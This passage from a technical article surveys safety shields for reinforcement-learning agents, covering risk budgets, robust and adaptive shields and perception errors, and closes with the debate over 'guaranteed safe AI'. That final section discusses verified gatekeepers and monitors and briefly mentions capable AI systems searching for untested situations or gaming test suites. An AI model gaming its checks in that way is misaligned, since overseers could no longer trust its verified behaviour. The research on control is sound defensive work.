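Heck and colleagues tested the shields on agents trained to maximise reward without regard for safety. With a limit of 0.2, the results were as follows, with the share of the agent's choices that each shield permitted in brackets:

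| Task | Risk without shield | Categorical shield | Additive threshold | Built from log | Built from log, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0.125 (73.5%) | 0.125 (96.8%) | 0.125 (73.5%) |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0 (77.1%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (90.8%) | 0.155 (92.4%) |
| Drone, smaller map | 0.240 | 0 (20.7%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (65.6%) | 0.054 (23.9%) |
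| Drone, larger map | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.200 (74.3%) | 0 (16%) |

The additive threshold blocked nothing on two tasks and exceeded the limit on both. On the larger drone map, it stayed within the limit and permitted more than any shield with a guarantee, but a designer could not have known that in advance. Memory made a large difference on both drone maps but did not help in power management. The optimistic shield did no better than the additive threshold, and the pessimistic shield was about as strict as the categorical one.

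Building a permissive shield takes a lot of data. Most of the log-based shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 additions. Once built, these shields are fast enough for many uses. They performed at least 1,600 checks per second in tests that included the simulation.

### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) make the agent divide its risk among branches in advance, so there is no need to guess about the other branches. They add to each state a number q, the highest probability of failure the agent is still allowed from there. An agent with a risk limit p starts with q = p.

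In the pair (s, q), the agent chooses a probability distribution v over the original actions and also a budget α(s′) for each possible next state s′. The choice is available if

Σ v(a) P(s, a)(s′) α(s′) ≤ q, summed over all a and s′, and α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′,

where β(s′) is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from s′. The agent's average future budget therefore cannot exceed its present one, and it cannot promise more safety than is possible. For a failure state, β is 1, so the budget there must be 1.

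If each combination of v and α is an action in a larger MDP, these conditions remove the combinations that could break the limit. Whether a combination stays depends only on s and q. The risk limit is therefore a refinement by restriction of the larger MDP, and the agent can maximise reward in the restricted MDP with an ordinary learning algorithm.

With a limit of 0.03, the robot starts in (Start, 0.03). It can take "short" and give Ledge a budget of 0.03. At Ledge it may cross with any probability c for which 0.01 + 0.04c ≤ 0.03, so the best choice is c = 0.5, which gives a return of 8.1. If the robot tosses a fair coin between the two routes, the budgets for Ledge and Corridor must average at most 0.03. It could give Ledge 0.05 and Corridor 0.01, but it could not spend nearly the whole limit on each, as the optimistic shield allowed.

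The safety proof uses induction on n to show that an agent in (s, q) fails within n steps with probability at most q. For n = 0, this bound holds because q is 1 in a failure state and the probability of failure is 0 elsewhere. If the bound holds for n, then after one step the agent is in some (s′, α(s′)) and fails within n more steps with probability at most α(s′). The average of these budgets is at most q, so the bound holds for n + 1. It therefore applies during training as well as afterwards.

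The larger MDP also preserves the best return possible within the limit. For any policy in the original MDP that meets the limit, the budget for each next state can be set to the policy's risk from that state. These budgets satisfy both conditions, so the policy has a counterpart in the larger MDP with the same return. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent needs no memory beyond s and q, and no randomness beyond the distribution v.

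Every policy in the larger MDP is safe, and every safe policy has a counterpart there. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem concerns shields that receive only a history and a proposed choice from the original MDP. In the coin example, an agent that is reckless only at Left and one that is reckless only at Right have identical histories until the coin lands. In the larger MDP they already differ before the toss, because the first announces budgets of 1 for Left and 0 for Right, and the second announces the reverse.

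A policy for the original MDP doesn't specify budgets, so someone has to add them, which requires knowing what the policy would do after each outcome of the coin flip. A shield of the kind in the theorem lacks that information. If the designer fixes the budgets at 1 and 0, the result is an ordinary shield for the original MDP, which is safe but interferes with the safe policy that is reckless only at Right. The larger MDP avoids this conflict by letting the agent choose how to divide the budget.

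The method assumes a finite MDP whose safety-related transition probabilities are known, but the rewards can be unknown. In practice, a program uses an upper estimate of β because an underestimate could break the guarantee. As the estimate improves, the best return approaches the true optimum if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. A limit of zero fails this condition, but the removal algorithm handles that case exactly.

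Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method with PPO on six simulated tasks, with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The method stayed within the limit throughout training, and it reached or nearly reached the highest possible reward in four small grid worlds. In two of these, the shortest path to the goal ran into lava, and the shielded agent took much longer to learn the safe route than an unshielded agent took to learn the unsafe one. Two standard algorithms that limit expected cost mostly learned to respect the limits but earned much less reward. One of them, CPO, found the best policy on two tasks when the limit was raised to 0.5, though more slowly.

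For a Pac-Man game, β was computed from a simplified model that ignored the coins but still had more than 100,000 states, so computing β is practical for fairly large problems. Learning is harder because the agent has to choose an action and also a budget for every possible next state.

### Spending the limit step by step

Goodall and Belardinelli simplify the agent's choices by giving each step t a fixed risk budget εₜ. Their shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then switching to a cautious backup policy is below εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The agent does not have to announce anything, and the method also works on products with automata.

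The conditions in their safety theorem are not quite enough to keep the total risk within the limit. The theorem requires that the step budgets add up to no more than the limit and that the backup policy meet the limit from the start. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and there are two steps with a budget of 0.025 each. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.04. At the second, the agent can choose between a safe action and one with a risk of 0.02. The backup policy's risk is 0.04, which meets the limit, and the shield permits the risky action because 0.02 is below 0.025. If the agent takes it, the total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98, or about 0.059.

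The total risk is at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step budgets. The theorem is therefore correct when that initial risk is zero, as with the delivery robot, which can always take the corridor. Otherwise, the step budgets should add up to the limit minus the backup policy's initial risk.

Fixed budgets can waste much of the limit. If the robot divides 0.03 equally between its decisions at Start and Ledge, each has a budget of 0.015. This permits "short" and "creep" but not "cross", even occasionally, so the best return is 7.2. With a limit of 0.015, each budget is 0.0075 and the shield blocks "short", although creeping has a total risk of only 0.01. The shield counts the same risk twice, at Start and at Ledge. Goodall and Belardinelli reduce this waste by subtracting only the immediate risk of each step from the remaining limit.

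They compared their method with the one that carries a budget in the state, giving both the exact transition probabilities:

| Task | Required safety | Return, step budgets | Return, budget in state | Safety, step budgets | Safety, budget in state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | −26.0 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 19.0 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
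| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

Two of the measured safety probabilities are below the requirement, but by no more than the reported sampling error. Agents with step budgets got higher returns on every task, although in theory only a budget in the state preserves the best return. On media streaming, the agent with a budget in its state used about a quarter of the risk it was allowed, so it had not learned to use its budget well. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to that agent's larger set of choices, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states.

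## What happens when the model is wrong or the state is misread

Every guarantee so far is about a model, and a model can be wrong in two ways. It can give an outcome the wrong probability, or it can leave out a possible outcome.

A model error can break categorical safety only if the model omits a possible outcome. If crossing the ledge fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, the removal algorithm deletes the same actions and the delivery robot still takes the corridor. But suppose the model treats walking down the corridor as harmless when it actually fails once in a thousand times. The algorithm keeps "walk", and over a thousand deliveries the robot falls at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

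Under a risk limit, both errors matter. With a limit of 0.03, the robot's best policy crosses half the time and creeps otherwise. If crossing really fails with probability 0.2, this policy has a risk of 0.105.

### Ruling out a fall

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. Suppose a designer watches a thousand walks and sees no falls. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of falling then runs from 0 to about 0.0037. If the true probability were one in a thousand, the designer would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no falls.

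A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, about 370 walks without a fall are enough to rule out falling at the same confidence level, but if it is 0.001, the designer needs about 3,700. The designer cannot confirm the assumption from the data, because a fall that happens once in a million walks would probably never appear.

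Without such an assumption, any action might lead to Failure, so the removal algorithm would delete everything. For categorical safety, the list of possible outcomes therefore has to come from other knowledge, such as the robot's mechanics or the building's floor plan.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

A designer who knows the possible outcomes but not their exact probabilities can use an interval MDP, like the one for the simulated car, which sets a lower and an upper bound on each transition's probability. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, require the lower bound to be above zero for every possible transition. Every MDP within the bounds then has the same possible transitions, and so the same largest safe refinement.

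For a risk limit, a program has to find nature's worst choice for each action. It starts by giving every outcome its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcome until that outcome reaches its upper bound, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. Suppose that crossing can also leave the robot where it started:

| Outcome of crossing | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst case |
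|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Still at Ledge | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Goal | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.93, which leaves 0.07. Failure takes 0.04 of this and Ledge takes the other 0.03.

A restriction that is safe in the worst case the bounds allow is also safe in reality if the true probabilities lie within those bounds.

This calculation treats every state and action separately. The same wind affects both crossing and creeping, but the model allows a gale during one and calm during the other. Evaluating a policy is NP-hard in general when the model includes such links, so many algorithms ignore them and give a more cautious answer. Letting the probabilities change on every visit does not make the answer more cautious. Suilen and colleagues restate a theorem of Iyengar that, when states and actions are treated separately, the best guaranteed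 reward is the same as if the probabilities for each were fixed.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine this idea with the earlier method that carries a risk budget in the state. The budgets for the next states must average at most the current budget, even under the worst transition probabilities the designer considers possible. Suppose the designer knows only that creeping fails with probability 0.005 to 0.02 and crossing with probability 0.04 to 0.07. If the robot crosses with probability c and creeps otherwise, its worst-case risk is 0.02 + 0.05c, so a limit of 0.03 allows c to be at most 0.2. At c = 0.2, its return is 7.56, compared with 8.1 if it knew the true probabilities, and its actual risk is 0.018.

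They prove that this shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case, apart from a small loss if the program only approximates the lowest achievable risk. Every permitted policy is also safe in the real MDP, with the same confidence that all the intervals are correct at once. For a model with 10,000 uncertain transitions and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval can have at most a 0.000005 probability of being wrong, which requires wide intervals or many samples.

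The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. When samples were few, shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level. The worst-case shields met it but earned less reward when samples were few, and in one Pac-Man task the smallest samples were too small to build a shield. With more samples, their reward approached that of a shield that used the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used 15 episodes, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments.

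Some errors come from simplifying the model instead of from a lack of data. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, train a drone's policy in a model where the drone tilts instantly to any angle the policy requests. A real drone takes time to tilt. If the policy has a risk of at most δ in the model, they prove that the real drone stays safe with probability at least

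1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the initial gap between the requested and actual tilt, α is the fraction of the gap that remains after each step, and β is how much a change in the requested tilt adds to the gap. D is the total change in the requested tilt over the flight, and L is how strongly a gap affects the drone's next position and velocity. For example, if δ is 0.01, L is 0.0005 per degree, e₀ is 0, β is 1, D is 40 degrees and α is 0.5, the guarantee is 0.95. Every manoeuvre adds to D, so on a long flight with many turns the guarantee eventually becomes useless.

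### Learning the probabilities while shielding

Sampling every action before training requires either a simulator or trying dangerous actions in the real environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, instead estimates the transition probabilities while the agent learns its task. The program starts with the set of possible transitions and, by default, updates its probability estimates and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

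The shield permits an action if, under the worst probabilities in the estimated intervals, the agent could stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, the shield permits actions whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest available.

A cautious shield blocks untried actions as well as dangerous ones, so the agent may never collect the data that would show that an action is safe. To avoid this, the agent takes a random action on 5 per cent of steps, even if the shield would block it. When the random actions also had to obey the shield, agents missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

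Because of these random steps, nothing guarantees safety during learning. If the delivery robot acted at random 5 per cent of the time, dashing alone would give it about an 80 per cent chance of falling within 1,000 deliveries. The default intervals also have no guarantee for a finite amount of data, although they converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps visiting every transition. An alternative method gives intervals with a stated confidence, but it needs more data, and its intervals sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

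In most of the environments, the learned shield still led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The table shows the average reward of the final policies in four environments, followed by the probability that an episode is unsafe:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft avoiding a collision | Ant passing a predator | Grid with sinkholes | Craft near a gravity well |
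|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.9; 12.9% | −10.7; 9.7% | 78.7; 5.4% | −2.3; 0% |
| 1,000 | 14.9; 8.3% | 5.3; 4.5% | 57.1; 3.6% | 8.3; 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.7; 7.0% | 6.1; 4.0% | 57.9; 3.6% | 12.9; 8.2% |

No schedule was best everywhere. On the aircraft task, the risk exceeded 5 per cent under every schedule, although the shield assumed worst-case probabilities. The agent had more data about routes it had already used, so those routes had narrower intervals and looked safer than unexplored ones. The shield then kept the agent on familiar routes, even if a safer route existed.

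In the fifth environment, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and one riskier but with a higher reward. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and failed in 40 per cent of episodes. The agent never failed when the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

### When a camera reports the wrong state

Even with a correct model, a shield can permit a dangerous action if the robot is on the ledge but its camera indicates that it is in the corridor. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the perception system output a set of possible states instead of a single one, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether the corridor floor is wet must use its treads.

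The sets come from a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its usual form, the designer collects images that were not used to train the neural network and whose true states are known, and records the probability the network assigns to each image's true state. The designer then picks a cutoff that, say, 95 per cent of these probabilities reach. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability reaches the cutoff.

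The set contains the true state with probability at least 95 per cent if the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. This is an average over all images, so the network could still be wrong most of the time in a rare state, such as the edge of a taxiway. The probability also applies to each image separately, and if errors were independent, there would be a 79 per cent chance that at least one set in 30 steps omitted the true state.

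The shield makes the assumption about images hard to satisfy, because it changes where the robot goes and therefore what its camera sees. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield running and repeating the process, but leave this to future work. They do not prove a safety guarantee for misread states, even for a single step.

The theorem applies only when perception is perfect. If every permitted action leaves a risk of at most λ over the shield's lookahead, the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the agent starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action. With the strictest setting in the experiments, λ = 0.1, this limit is 96 per cent after 30 steps, so it is of little use for long runs.

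The experiments used a simulated wheeled robot as a stand-in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The model has 15 safe states, which combine five ranges of distance with three of heading. Calibration used 15 per cent of the 5,500 images, and the coverage levels tested were 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent. At the highest level, only about four calibration images fall below the cutoff, so the cutoff depends on very little data.

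The sets generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, compared with a shield that relied on a single estimate. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot also completed more runs. At higher coverage, the sets were so large that the robot often had no permitted action. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight would need a different fallback.

### Tracking every possible state

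An agent can also keep track of every state it might be in without estimating probabilities. After each action, it lists all the states the action could lead to from any state on its current list, then removes those that could not produce what it now observes. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) build shields on these lists in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*.

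Such a shield guarantees safety if the model includes every possible transition and observation. It suits simple sensors better than cameras, because if any state could produce a misleading image, no image rules out any state, and the lists of possible states never get shorter.

The number of possible lists grows very quickly with the number of states. A model with 15 states has 32,767 of them, and one with 100 states has more than 10³⁰. Carr and colleagues therefore split the model into overlapping parts, compute a shield for each, and permit an action only if every shield does. For one maze, this cut the computation from 598 seconds to 55. For a larger maze, computing a single shield exceeded the time limit, while the split version took 1,605 seconds.

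The combined shield provably never lets the agent enter a forbidden state, but it can still have dead ends, as an intersection of safe refinements can. If the delivery robot's model is split so that Start is in the first part and the other states are in the second, the first part's shield treats Ledge as an exit and permits "short", and the second part's shield then permits no action at Ledge. To prevent this, the designer has to mark Ledge as unsafe in the first part and recompute its shield.

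### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for far more capable AI systems. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", requires a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in the model. For the delivery robot, the MDP is the world model, avoiding Failure is the specification, and the proof about the removal algorithm takes the place of the verifier.

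The case for this approach is that testing covers only the situations someone tries, while a capable AI system or attacker can search for ones nobody tested. A proof covers every situation in the model. David Dalrymple argues in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, that this also makes a proof checker harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests.

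The approach has worked for some real software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme on the subject, Ammann cites an American military research project whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter. Proving such software correct has taken far more work as systems grew, but Ammann expects AI tools to change that.

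In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather put the effort into identifying specific threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of rules a proof needs, and doubts that verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Making proofs easier to produce would not resolve either objection, because both concern what the proof assumes.

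Refinement is difficult to apply to a general-purpose assistant. If the designer leaves out ways the assistant's actions could cause harm, the safety proof gives false confidence. But including every conceivable way means that almost any action might lead to harm, so the removal algorithm leaves the assistant with no actions it can take.

Proponents can reply that a useful guarantee does not require a perfect model or zero risk. Ammann's plan allows for uncertain probabilities and for specifications that limit how much a system raises the risk of harm compared with doing nothing, which helps when doing nothing is also risky. The plan also proposes monitors that check whether observations still fit the model, although a monitor may detect an error only after the harm has begun. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn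 models that a program can verify, and cites earlier work that measures the error in such models. But measuring the error in situations the agent has met gives no limit on the error in new ones.

Specifying what counts as failure is a separate difficulty. A hospital can list falls and collisions as failure states, but manipulation and unfair decisions are much harder to define. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of agents built on language models, finds that automatic translations of plain-language requirements into formal ones are usually syntactically correct but often have the wrong meaning. It also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably produce safe, completed tasks.

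Ammann agrees that as proofs become easier, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. This partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, since identifying threats also relies on a model of what could go wrong, and a program can search a formal model for cases its authors missed. But the program cannot find a kind of harm that the model cannot represent.

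ARIA's programme now focuses more on settings that are easier to model. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. A firewall's code already defines most of the transitions that a proof has to cover. Ammann lists medical devices and robots that work around people as possible later applications. For those, engineers would also have to model the physical surroundings and the people.
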